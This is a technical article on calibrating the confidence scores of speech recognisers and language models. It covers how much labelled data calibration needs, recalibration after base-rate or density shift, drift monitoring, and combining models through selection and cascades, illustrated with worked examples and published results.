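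To run the test on two models, a developer pools equal numbers of labelled outputs from each, computes the EER, calibrates each model with a map fitted on other outputs, and computes the pooled EER again. The developer must compare the two pooled values with each other, because a pooled EER can be lower than either model's own. This happens because knowing which model produced an output helps predict whether it is right. For example, if one model is right 95% of the time and the other 50%, and each gives all its outputs the same score, each has an EER of 50%, but the pooled EER after calibration is 27.5%.

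A good pooled EER shows that two models' scores share a scale, but the scores may still not match the actual probabilities of being correct. Applying the same strictly increasing function to both models' calibrated scores can distort them without changing the pooled EER, so NCE or calibration loss should be reported with it.

### Symptoms and remedies

The table assumes that all measurements come from outputs not used to fit the map.

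| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Negative NCE, low EER | Scores rank well but have the wrong scale | Fit a rising map, such as Platt scaling on logits |
| NCE rises after calibration, EER stays the same | The map corrected the scale and kept the order | None needed, unless the EER is too high for the application |
| Small calibration loss, high EER | The score contains little information about correctness | Add inputs such as word identity, context or hidden states |
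| Low ECE, resolution near zero | Scores cluster around the base rate | Use a different score |
| EER rises after calibration | Ties, or accidental dips in the map | Use a smoother map that always rises |
| EER falls on the calibration set only | The map has fitted noise | Smooth more, or force the map to rise |
| ECE changes greatly with the number of bins | Too few outputs per bin, or scores bunched at a few values | Fill bins equally, give each repeated value its own bin, or report calibration loss |
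| Low EER for each model, high pooled EER | The models' scores have different scales | Calibrate each model separately |
| Low pooled EER, negative NCE | The models share a scale that does not match the observed frequencies | Calibrate each model on labelled outputs |
| Good EER, many errors at the application's threshold | The threshold does not suit the current scores or accuracy target | Recalibrate, then measure errors at that threshold |

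## How much calibration data is needed and when to recalibrate

Fitting a calibration map requires labelled outputs for inputs that the model did not see in training. The model's scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones better on training examples than on new inputs, so a map fitted to training examples overstates how likely high-scoring outputs are to be correct.

Suppose a recogniser's scores are logits, and the scores of correct and incorrect words both follow Gaussian curves with a variance of 4:

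| | Training recordings | New recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Words correct | 98% | 90% |
| Mean score of correct words | 4 | 3 |
| Mean score of incorrect words | 0 | 1 |
| Calibrated value of a score of 4 | 0.997 | 0.961 |

The last row comes from the closed form for Gaussian densities. With the map from the training recordings, a developer would expect 3 errors in every 1,000 new words that score 4, but there would be 39.

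### Keeping the sets apart

The calibration set must also exclude any data used to train a confidence network. Jia and Van hamme trained their recogniser on one part of an audiobook collection and their confidence network on another, and tested both on a third. Fitting a calibration map to the confidence network's scores would require a fourth part.

Jeon and colleagues say that the counts and densities in their formula are estimated from training data, but they do not specify whether this means the 83,860 utterances used to train their confidence networks. If it does, their maps were probably too steep for new speech. The effect may have been small, because each network had a single hidden layer of 20 to 40 nodes and little room to memorise so many utterances. They measured their results on 38,110 other utterances, so overfitting could have worsened the calibration but not inflated the reported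 figures. Taking the labelled scores from held-out speech avoids the problem.

When labels are scarce, cross-fitting uses every output for both fitting and testing. A program divides the outputs into, say, five parts, fits a map on four, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until it has held out each part once. The result depends on how the outputs are divided. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, recalibrated 33 versions of the model Laya. When they divided 1,065 test items at random, recalibration helped 31 of the 33 versions. When they held out one of the seven source datasets at a time, it helped only 21. Random division puts items from the same source on both sides, so the test items resemble the fitting items more than new data will. In speech, all recordings of one speaker should therefore stay in the same part.

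Thresholds can also overfit the data used to choose them. Alves and Vermeersch chose thresholds on 90% of their answers and checked them on the remaining 10%. For one of their text-only classifiers, a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy gave only 94.2% on the held-out answers, so 5.8% of accepted answers were wrong instead of the intended 3%.

### At least thirty errors of each kind

*The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011) gives a rule of thumb from speaker recognition. The calibration set and a separate test set should each be large enough for the calibrated system to make at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at every threshold of interest. The number comes from an older guideline, Doddington's Rule of 30. If errors are independent, a count of 30 has a standard error of about 5.5, or 18%, so the true error rate is within about 30% of the measured one nine times out of ten.

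For a model that is 95% accurate, $N$ outputs contain $0.95N$ correct and $0.05N$ incorrect ones. The number of outputs the rule requires depends on the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the threshold. Here are four illustrative thresholds:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Outputs for 30 misses | Outputs for 30 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 60% | 3,158 | 1,000 |
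| Equal error rate | 20% | 20% | 158 | 3,000 |
| Strict | 40% | 5% | 79 | 12,000 |
| Very strict | 70% | 1% | 45 | 60,000 |

The larger number in each row is the number of words needed. About 3,000 words are enough for the first two thresholds. The last one, where 99.8% of accepted words are correct, needs 60,000 because it accepts only one in every hundred incorrect words.

In 2010 NIST moved its speaker-recognition evaluation to a much stricter threshold, which made false alarms scarce. Brümmer and de Villiers obtained more by pairing recordings of different speakers, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of speakers. This method doesn't work for speech recognition, where getting more calibration data requires transcribing more speech.

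The rule also assumes independent errors, an assumption that Brümmer and de Villiers themselves question for scores from the same speaker. If each recording has 20 words and errors within a recording have a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 words carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

### What smaller sets can do

Much smaller sets can improve the average calibration error. Khan and Misri measured how many labelled items each map needed per group of similar questions to get close to its best result, or to that of temperature scaling. Laya was right on about 69% of their items, so even ten items contained about three errors. The last column gives the number of outputs that would contain as many errors at 95% accuracy:

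| Map | Items per group | Errors among them | Outputs needed at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 | 3 | 60 |
| Platt scaling | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Histogram binning | 40 | 12 | 240 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 25 | 500 |

A model that is 95% accurate will make no errors in a sample of ten outputs about 60% of the time. With 320 items per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error of the four methods.

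Studies of language models give similar figures for isotonic regression. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that 50 labelled answers to mathematics problems were often enough, but that easy datasets needed more, as would be expected if the limiting factor is the number of errors. *BAS* (2026), which kept its calibration and test questions strictly separate, reports near-best results with 50 to 100 answers and much worse results with 25 or fewer.

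A guarantee about errors takes more data. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *RouteNLP*, built a system that tries a cheap language model and passes doubtful answers to a more expensive one. They wanted at most 5% of cases to be bad answers that the system kept:

| Calibration examples | Bad answers kept | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.2% | 3.4% to 14.4% |
| 250 | 5.8% | 3.4% to 9.6% |
| 500 | 4.2% | 2.5% to 6.6% |
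| 1,000 | 3.9% | 2.7% to 5.5% |

The intervals overlap so much that the improvement could partly be chance, and even 1,000 examples do not rule out a rate above 5%.

Calibration models with many inputs also keep improving for longer as data is added. Yu and colleagues, who used the identity of each word as well as the speech engine's score, varied the size of the calibration set for command-and-control speech. Increasing it from 2,000 to 15,000 words raised the NCE from 0.133 to 0.209 and lowered the EER from 30.6% to 21.2%. The fall in EER shows that the extra words improved the ranking. Platt scaling applies an increasing function to a single score, which can't change the ranking however much data is used, so it would level off much earlier and at worse performance.

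Each kind of output may need enough labels of its own. Laya's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.073 over all of Khan and Misri's items. But on questions with eleven or more options, its average confidence was 0.95 and its accuracy was 0.72, while on questions with three to five options it was underconfident by 0.05. These errors partly cancelled in the total. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall gap to 0.173, while using a separate temperature for each group lowered the average gap across groups from 0.143 to 0.073.

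Small groups can also look miscalibrated by chance. In Khan and Misri's simulations, a perfectly calibrated score could show a gap of up to about 0.20 in a group of 25 items, and up to about 0.05 in a group of 681. A gap within the range expected for a group's size doesn't justify fitting a separate map for that group.

### An interval around a calibrated value

The bootstrap estimates how much the calibrated value at a raw score $y$ might have differed with another calibration set of the same size. Each repeat draws recordings at random from the original set, with replacement, refits the map, and computes a new value at $y$. After many repeats, the middle 95% of these values form an interval.

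```
function interval(y, recordings, fit_map, repeats = 2000):
    values = empty list
    repeat the next three lines `repeats` times:
        sample = len(recordings) random recordings, with replacement
        new_map = fit_map(all labelled words in sample)
        append new_map(y) to values
    return the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of values
```

Resampling single words instead of whole recordings can make the interval too narrow. Suppose 100 words have the same raw score and 80 of them are correct. Resampling single words gives an interval of about 0.72 to 0.88. But suppose the words come from 20 recordings with five words each, and all five are correct in 16 recordings and wrong in the other four. Resampling recordings then gives 0.60 to 0.95.

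If fitting includes choosing a setting, such as the steepness in the density formula, the program should repeat that choice for each resample. To compare two models, it should use the same resampled inputs for both, as Alves and Vermeersch did, because the difference between the models is then less noisy than either model's value.

The bootstrap fails in score ranges where the calibration set has no errors. If 50 words score above 0.98 and all of them are correct, every resample gives an accuracy of 100% in that range, and the confidence interval has zero width. Yet a recogniser with a true accuracy of 94% on such words would get all 50 right about 5% of the time.

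### When only the base rate changes

A calibrated probability includes the base rate of the calibration set. If the base rate changes but the score densities of correct and incorrect outputs stay the same, the likelihood ratio at each score is still valid and only the base odds need replacing. With an old base rate $\pi_0$ and a new one $\pi_1$, a calibrated probability $p_0$ becomes $p_1$, where

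$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times\frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

A calibrated value of 0.80 has odds of 4. If the base rate is 90%, the base odds are 9, so the likelihood ratio is 4/9. This is below 1, so the score was evidence against the output even though 0.80 looks high. At a base rate of 60%, the base odds are 1.5 and the new odds are 4/9 × 1.5 = 0.67, or a probability of 0.40.

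| Calibrated at a base rate of 90% | Likelihood ratio | Corrected for a base rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 2.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* suggests having the system output likelihood ratios, so that each application can combine them with its own base rate. Correcting for the base rate does not fix errors in the original calibration map. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, an error in the log odds stays the same size, while the error in the probability may grow or shrink. For example, if the original 0.80 should have been 0.85, then the corrected 0.40 should have been 0.49, and the error has grown from five percentage points to nine.

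A random sample of 200 labelled outputs gives the new base rate to within about seven percentage points. It is also possible to estimate it without labels. If a threshold has a miss rate $M$ and a false alarm rate $F$, and the application now accepts a share $a$ of all outputs, then

$$\pi_1=\frac{a-F}{1-M-F}$$

With a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 30%, an acceptance rate of 66% implies a base rate of 60%. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), this method works well as long as the densities have not changed. If noise had raised the miss rate to 25%, the application would accept only 57% of outputs at the same base rate, and the formula, still using the 10% miss rate, would give a base rate of 45%. Other methods estimate the new base rate from the calibrated probabilities themselves, but according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*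 (2026), overconfident classifiers need calibration before this can work.

### When the score densities move

*Shift Happens* (2021) calls a change in class shares alone "prior probability shift" and distinguishes it from changes in the inputs or in their relation to the classes. When the classes are correct and incorrect outputs, the base rate rarely changes alone. The correction is exact if, for example, someone added randomly chosen errors to the calibration set. In use, the base rate usually falls because the inputs have become harder, which tends to change the scores as well.

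EER does not depend on the base rate, so if it changes by more than chance would explain, at least one density has moved. Huo and colleagues found that Whisper's EER rose as they added noise to recordings, so the base rate could not have been the only thing that changed. The share of all tokens that were wrong but scored above 0.7 rose from 5% in mild noise to 11% in heavy noise. Choosing a separate temperature for each noise level lowered the average gap between score and accuracy in heavy noise only from 0.086 to 0.082. Huo and colleagues' network, which adjusted suspicious tokens individually, lowered it to 0.036.

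A confidence score that works well on one kind of speech can be worse than always predicting the base rate on another. The word-level network that Jia and Van hamme trained on audiobooks had an NCE of −0.198 on Common Voice. Retraining it on 20,000 Common Voice utterances, with the recogniser unchanged, raised the NCE to 0.412. The probability that a correct word scored above an incorrect one rose from 0.78 to 0.89, so retraining improved the ranking of words as well as the scale of the scores.

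The loss was milder in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, where calibration data that did not match the test conditions gave an NCE of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for matched data. Mismatched data was still much better than none. Developers without transcripts from the new domain can instead use automatically produced transcripts and an extra language model. *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) reports large gains from these on recorded talks and telephone calls, again without changing the recogniser.

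Language models show the same range of outcomes. Alves and Vermeersch applied their trained head, without refitting it, to six new question datasets, where the language model's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 95% to 88%, and the share of correct answers accepted fell from 76% to 63%. They could not separate the effect of the base rate from that of the densities, but their figures allow a rough calculation. With the old densities, the new base rate alone would have reduced the accuracy of accepted answers to about 89%, so it can explain most of that drop. The share of correct answers accepted does not depend on the base rate, so it must have fallen because correct answers received lower scores than before.

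Refitting the map can deal with such a change as long as the scores still rank the outputs usefully. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), the probability that a small language model's correct output scored above an incorrect one fell from 0.84 to 0.66 on news and 0.63 on tweets. When confidence was instead measured by agreement among repeated samples, the most confident outputs were no longer the most accurate, which no increasing map can correct. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) describes a more extreme case, where the ranking was close to random on much harder biomedical questions. A different score is the only remedy in that case.

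Reusing a calibration map from another domain is risky even within one subject. Ma and colleagues found that maps for mathematics problems often transferred well from one dataset or model to a second, but not from the second back to the first. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a calibrator that used token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when it was fitted on one area of mathematics and applied to another.

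### Monitoring

Frequent checks for lost calibration produce false alarms unless the test accounts for repeated testing. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the example of a daily test at the 5% significance level, which would raise about 18 false alarms a year on a model that stayed calibrated. It proposes a monitor that controls the false alarm rate no matter how often someone checks it.

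The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* is another option. The user first specifies a loss of calibration worth detecting, for example that the true odds have halved. A calibrated score of 0.80 would then really mean 0.67. Each labelled output adds the logarithm of how much better this alternative predicts its label than the calibrated score does:

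$$\text{correct: }\ln\frac{0.67}{0.80}=-0.18,\qquad \text{incorrect: }\ln\frac{0.33}{0.20}=+0.51$$

The sum resets to zero whenever it becomes negative. While the model is calibrated, outputs with this score lower the sum by 0.04 on average. If the odds have halved, they raise it by 0.05, so it would take roughly 80 such outputs to reach an alarm limit of 4. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but slows detection.

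The labels have to come from a random sample of all outputs. If people review only low-scoring outputs, they won't notice when the high-scoring ones become less reliable. Alves and Vermeersch therefore recommend also reviewing some high-confidence answers, to detect drift and to collect data for retraining.

Unlabelled scores can give an earlier warning. If only the base rate has changed, the distribution of new scores must still be a mixture of the two old densities, so if no mixture fits, at least one of those densities has changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a related method that estimates calibration quality from summaries of new data, such as average risk scores. It also describes another method, which uses labels to detect drift and then identifies the recent stable data to use for recalibration. Unlabelled scores cannot reveal every problem, because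 outputs can become less accurate while their scores stay the same.

How often to recalibrate depends on how quickly conditions change. Guo and colleagues recalibrated weekly during an eight-week trial with about 5,000 customer-service queries a day, and the share of bad answers kept was 4.8%, just under their 5% limit. In a separate test with a new domain, that share reached 8.1%. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared strategies over nine yearly periods. Recalibrating on a fixed schedule lowered the average calibration error but made it fluctuate more. Retraining or recalibrating only when there were signs of drift took one retraining and two recalibrations, and cost about 73% less than continual retraining, with slightly worse discrimination.

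### After a model update

A new model needs a new map, even if it is more accurate than the old one, because both its base rate and its score densities may be different. Guo and colleagues replaced one of their language models during the trial without retraining the component that assigns queries to models, but they still list thresholds and quality labels as things to update after a change of model. For a speech recogniser, the routine can reuse existing transcripts:

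1. Keep a set of transcribed recordings out of the training data of every future recogniser and confidence network, and add recent recordings to it regularly.
2. Run the new recogniser on the set and align its output with the transcripts again. The old labels no longer apply, because the new recogniser makes different errors.
3. Fit a new map on some of the speakers, and compute NCE, EER and the base rate on the others, both overall and for each important group.
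4. Choose the application's thresholds again, and count the misses and false alarms at each one. If there are fewer than 30 of either, label more data or treat the threshold as provisional.
5. Release the map together with the recogniser under one version number, and restart the monitoring chart.
6. Check that the running system returns the same calibrated values as the test.

Khan and Misri's files show why the last step is necessary. The released version of Laya stores a temperature of 0.1006 for questions with eleven or more options, but the software raises any value below 0.5 to 0.5 when it runs. None of the 30 retrained versions contained separate temperatures for the groups, and 25 had a temperature at the upper limit of 5.

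## Comparing and combining calibrated outputs

Once each model has its own calibration map, highest-confidence selection can use calibrated scores instead of raw ones. Jeon and colleagues argue that this method is then at least as accurate as the best single model, provided the scores are true probabilities. Their argument is nearly right, but calibrating each model separately does not guarantee that the scores are true probabilities.

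### The argument for selection

Let $C_k$ be the calibrated score of model $k$. If the score is the true probability that the output is correct, the model's accuracy is the average score, $E[C_k]$. Selection keeps the output with the highest score, so its accuracy is the average of the highest score, and

$$E[\max(C_1,\dots,C_n)] \;\ge\; E[C_k]\quad\text{for every } k$$

The inequality holds because the highest score on any input is at least as high as model $k$'s score. The earlier models A and B fit this pattern, since calibrated selection was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 89% for A alone.

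Choosing the output with the highest calibrated score among several models can yield a set of outputs whose accuracy is lower than their average score. Calibration means that 80% of all the outputs that a model scores 0.8 are correct. Selection keeps only those for which every other model had a lower score, and a smaller share of these may be correct.

### Two calibrated models that do worse together

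Suppose half of the inputs are easy and half are hard. Model 1 cannot tell them apart and always gives a score of 0.8. Model 2 can tell them apart, but it is less accurate on both kinds:

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of Model 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of Model 1 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Score of Model 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of Model 2 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
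| Highest score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of selection | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Both models are calibrated, but selecting by score takes Model 2's output on easy inputs, where Model 1 is always right, and Model 1's output on hard inputs. The scores of the selected outputs imply an accuracy of 85%, but the actual accuracy is 75%, five percentage points lower than with Model 1 alone.

Selecting the model with the highest score for each input can be less accurate than using any one of the models alone. Suppose half the inputs are easy and half are hard. Model 1 always gives a score of 0.5 and is right on every easy input and no hard ones. Model 2 gives a score of 0.6 on easy inputs and is right on 60% of them, and gives 0.4 on hard inputs and is right on 40% of them. Each model is right 50% of the time overall. Selection uses Model 2 on easy inputs and Model 1 on hard ones, so it is right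 30% of the time.

Better calibration maps for the separate models would not help, because both models' scores already match their accuracy exactly. The missing information is in the other model's score. When Model 2's score drops to 0.5, the input is hard, so Model 1's output is less reliable too. A set of scores is jointly calibrated if each one takes this into account:

$$P(\text{model } k \text{ is correct}\mid C_1,\dots,C_n)=C_k$$

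Under this condition, Jeon and colleagues' argument is valid. In the table, Model 1's jointly calibrated scores are 1.0 on easy inputs and 0.6 on hard ones, while Model 2's stay at 0.9 and 0.5. Selection then always keeps Model 1 and is right 80% of the time.

Separate calibration is enough if the other models' scores add no information about whether a given model is right. The example with A and B relied on this assumption, which is rarely realistic. For instance, background noise makes all recognisers less accurate, but it may lower one recogniser's score more than another's. Selection can still work despite some of this dependence, because it only requires the highest score to belong to the output most likely to be correct.

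Errors in the calibration maps cause a similar shortfall. Suppose several models are each 80% likely to be right on an input, but their calibrated scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest score tends to be an overestimate. It averages 83% with two models and 87% with nine, although every output has an 80% chance of being correct. An application that compares the selected score with a threshold therefore needs another calibration map fitted to the selected outputs.

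### Nine Siri recognisers

Jeon and colleagues tested selection on nine American English recognisers that Apple had used for Siri at different times. For each recogniser, they trained several confidence networks on 83,860 utterances, kept the one with the lowest EER on another 38,127, and used a further 38,110 for testing.

A speech recogniser produces many candidate words for each stretch of sound. The confidence network scored all of them, using inputs such as how well each word fitted the sound, how many speech sounds it contained, and whether it was in the recogniser's top-ranked transcript. Choosing the sequence of candidates with the highest mean confidence slightly lowered every recogniser's word error rate, from 4.80% to 4.76% for the best recogniser and from 12.26% to 12.00% for the worst.

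The networks' EER of 3.42% and NCE of 0.868, mentioned earlier, are from before calibration. Both figures cover all candidate words, including those the recogniser left out of its transcripts. Many of the omitted words are probably easy to reject, so the figures may be better than they would be for the transcribed words alone.

To combine recognisers, Jeon and colleagues took one transcript from each and kept the one with the highest mean word confidence. Nine recognisers can form 502 groups of two or more. With raw scores, selection had a lower WER than the best recogniser in only 110 of them; with scores calibrated by the density formula, it did in all 502. These are the three groups for which they published WERs:

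| Recognisers combined | Best single recogniser | Selection by raw score | Selection by calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | 6.84% | 7.24% | 6.80% |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 | 4.76% | 4.39% | 4.63% |
| 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 4.76% | 5.33% | 4.61% |

The calibrated scores were much more dependable, but the gains were small. In these three groups, selection removed between 0.6% and 3.2% of the best recogniser's errors. The 502 groups provide less evidence than 502 independent tests would, because they overlap and all use the same utterances. Recogniser 5, the most accurate, belongs to 255 of the groups, and Recogniser 6 is the best member of another 127, so more than three quarters of the comparisons are with one of these two.

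In the second row, choosing outputs by raw score removed 7.8% of the best recogniser's errors, while choosing by calibrated score removed only 2.7%. In a large sample, choosing the output most likely to be correct given all the scores should work at least as well as any other rule based on those scores, including picking the output with the highest raw score. The calibrated scores in this group were therefore probably not jointly calibrated. Smoothing in the density formula may also have blurred useful differences between high scores.

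The mean of a transcript's calibrated word scores estimates the share of its recognised words that are correct, even if errors come in runs, but it does not count missing words. Selecting the transcript with the highest mean can therefore favour an incomplete one. Suppose a speaker says five words. A transcript with only three of them, each scored 0.95, would be chosen over a complete transcript with each word scored 0.90, although the shorter transcript's WER is at least 40%.

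### What the Siri test leaves open

Jeon and colleagues did not report NCE after calibration, so it is unclear how closely the calibrated scores matched the observed frequencies. They also did not try Platt scaling, isotonic regression or any other calibration map. The test therefore supports calibrating scores before comparing them, but gives no reason to prefer the density formula over other maps.

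They also do not report how often selection chose each recogniser. Calibration gives an accurate recogniser higher scores through its base rate, so selection may simply have favoured the better recogniser. It would do so with a steepness of 1.8, which gives flat maps for scores between 0 and 1. Always choosing the best recogniser would only tie with it, so the 502 wins must include some useful switches, though perhaps only a few. For recognisers 2 and 7, the gain was four fewer errors per 10,000 words.

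A useful comparison would be a simpler rule that corrects for each recogniser's overall accuracy by adding a constant to its raw logits. If this rule did as well as the density formula, correcting for overall accuracy would explain most of the benefit. It would also help to know the share of transcripts taken from each recogniser, and the WER on the utterances where the chosen transcript came from a recogniser other than the best one.

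Recent results from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, show how much these shares matter. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, tested selection without calibration, using 34 ways of scoring answers, 24 groups of models and 20 datasets. One group paired GLM-4.6V-Flash with a version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before it answers. These are their results on university-level questions (MMMU), mathematics (MathVista) and reading text in pictures (OCRBench):

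| | MMMU | MathVista | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM alone | 62.5 | 71.4 | 85.7 |
| Qwen alone | 67.7 | 81.7 | 87.9 |
| Selection by "P(True) Confidence" | 62.4 | 71.4 | 85.7 |
| Selection by first-token probability | 67.6 | 81.7 | 87.9 |
| Selection by "P(True) Search" | 70.7 | 83.8 | 88.9 |

Both P(True) methods ask each model whether its own answer is true. P(True) Search looks for the word "True" or "False" in the reply and uses the probability of that token. The other two rows each nearly match a single model's results, which suggests that selection almost always chose GLM in one and Qwen in the other. First-token probability looks safe here only because it happened to favour the better model. P(True) Search beat both models on all three tests. But when Smith and Ferrie paired GLM with the version of Qwen that answers directly, P(True) Search scored 66.7 on MMMU, well below the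 72.3 that this version of Qwen scored alone.

Smith and Ferrie conclude that selection without training can work, but the best scoring method depends on the models, the dataset and the wording of the prompt. They recommend starting with several answers from one strong model, whose scores share a scale. With three runs of the reasoning version of Qwen, P(True) Search scored 70.0 on MMMU, compared with 68.4 for the best single run. If selection fails in this setup, the result is still about as good as one run of a strong model.

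### Fitting a selector to all the scores

A selector trained on all the models' scores together can learn how they relate. Gitman, Lavrukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-based Ensembles of End-to-End Speech Recognition Models*, used logistic regression for this. With two models, it reduces to the rule

$$a\,c_1+b\,c_2>t$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the confidence scores and $a$, $b$ and $t$ come from labelled examples. They used only 100 utterances from each dataset for fitting.

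The labels did not record whether a transcript was correct. Gitman and colleagues assigned one model to each dataset in advance and trained the selector to predict that model. In one test, they fine-tuned a general English recogniser on CORAAL, a collection of regional African American speech, and then combined the original with the fine-tuned version. The table gives the WERs on CORAAL and on two collections for which the original was the assigned model:

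| | LibriSpeech | VoxPopuli | CORAAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recogniser | 3.73% | 6.37% | 31.23% |
| Fine-tuned recogniser | 5.25% | 10.51% | 8.29% |
| Selector | 3.82% | 6.57% | 8.72% |
| Selector, threshold favouring the original | 3.76% | 6.39% | 9.77% |
| Selector, threshold favouring the fine-tuned version | 4.31% | 8.85% | 8.33% |

The selector kept nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning and avoided most of the damage to recognition of other kinds of speech. Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the threshold, without retraining either recogniser.

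On CORAAL, the selector chose the assigned model 88.0% of the time when the confidence score was the product of token probabilities, and 94.1% when it was an entropy score. The best of 2,960 variants of the score reached 95.3%, but Gitman and colleagues warn that a score tuned in this way may not be well calibrated. The selector's own output estimates which collection an utterance resembles, so it isn't a confidence score either, and the model assigned to that collection doesn't always transcribe the utterance best. In a test on British and Irish accents, the selector had a lower WER than the fine-tuned model for one group of speakers because it sometimes chose the original recogniser, which was not the assigned model, for utterances that the original transcribed better.

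Predicting correctness from all the scores gives something closer to joint calibration. If $\ell_j$ is the logit of model $j$'s score, a simple map for model $k$ is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{model } k \text{ is correct})=b_k+\sum_j a_{kj}\,\ell_j$$

Platt scaling is the special case where model $k$ is calibrated using only its own score. The joint version has $n(n+1)$ parameters for $n$ models, which is 6 for two models and 90 for nine, while separate Platt scaling has only 4 and 18. The joint version also needs outputs from all the models on the same inputs.

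If the only aim is to choose between two models, less information is needed:

$$P(1\text{ right})-P(2\text{ right})=P(1\text{ right},\,2\text{ wrong})-P(2\text{ right},\,1\text{ wrong})$$

A labelled input shows which of two models to prefer only if exactly one of them gets it right. If each model is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, this happens on only about 95 of 1,000 inputs. Shared errors reduce this number further. A calibration set that is large enough for each model separately can therefore be too small for a selector.

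Selecting the answer with the highest score ignores whether the models agree, which is also useful information. Suppose two image classifiers choose among ten classes, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. They are right 99% of the time when they agree, but each is right only 45% of the time when they disagree. Two language models may phrase the same answer differently, so checking whether they agree requires a way to match equivalent answers.

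Another option is to have the same model score every output. *RACER* (2026), a method for choosing among language models, uses the model with the best published result on each dataset to rate all the candidates' answers. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* instead averaged both models' ratings in its test with LLaDA and Dream. A shared evaluator puts the scores on a common scale, but an answer rated 0.9 may still be more likely to be correct if it comes from a more accurate model. The evaluator's calibration is therefore worth checking separately for each model it rates.

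### Deciding whether to run a second model

Selection requires running every model. A cascade, like the system of Guo and colleagues, saves money by running the expensive model only when necessary. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule is to use the expensive model on input $x$ if

$$P(\text{expensive model correct}\mid x)-P(\text{cheap model correct}\mid x)>c$$

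where $c$ is the cost of the extra run, expressed as a probability. If $c$ is 0.05 and the two probabilities are 0.83 and 0.80, the cheap model's output is good enough.

Most cascades use only the cheap model's confidence to decide when to call the expensive one. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this is optimal if the expensive model is equally accurate on all inputs, because the difference in the models' expected accuracy then depends only on the cheap model's probability of being correct. It can fail if the expensive model is a specialist. For example, a recogniser trained on medical dictation may be no better than a general one on noisy street recordings, so sending it every low-confidence recording wastes money. Mislabelled data and changes in the inputs can cause similar failures.

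Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, estimate the difference from scores calibrated with temperature scaling for image models and Platt scaling for language models. On held-out data, the expected calibration error of an image classifier on ImageNet fell from 0.262 to 0.030. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the multiple-choice test MMLU, it fell only from 0.183 to 0.090, which still leaves an average gap of nine percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

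One method sorts the validation inputs by the small model's calibrated score and divides them into bins with equal numbers of inputs. In each bin, it subtracts the small model's average calibrated score from the large model's. The small model then handles new inputs that fall into the bins with the smallest differences, and the large model handles the rest. The number of bins left to the small model sets the balance between accuracy and computation.

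This gives only an average for each bin. If the large model is right on half of the inputs in a bin and wrong on the other half, the method sends all of them to the same model. Comparing average scores also fails on the example of easy and hard inputs. If Model 2 is the small model and Model 1 is the large one, the large model's average score is 0.1 lower than the small model's on easy inputs and 0.3 higher on hard ones. A router that uses the large model wherever its average score is higher reaches 75%, the same as selection.

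Replacing the average scores with the measured accuracy in each bin fixes the example. Model 1 is ten percentage points more accurate in both bins, so the router always uses it and reaches 80% accuracy. The validation inputs already have labels, so measuring accuracy needs no extra data, but each bin must contain enough inputs for a stable estimate.

Hao and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the small and large models the cascade recovered, averaged over all possible shares of inputs sent to the large model. Random routing scores 0.5. With Platt scaling, a cascade of Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 0.70 on MMLU and 0.75 on the mathematics test GSM8K. Other calibration maps gave nearly the same results, partly because a strictly increasing map leaves the small model's bins unchanged and can affect only the estimated difference in each bin.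 Adding heavy noise to ImageNet images lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.64, and adding heavy fog lowered it to 0.54, which is close to random.

They also combined two image classifiers, each about 82% accurate, and report a peak accuracy of 90%. An eight-point gain over both models requires each to be right while the other is wrong on at least 8% of all inputs. That is possible, but the evidence for the 90% figure is a plotted curve. It would be easier to judge if they had published counts of how often each model was right when the other was wrong.

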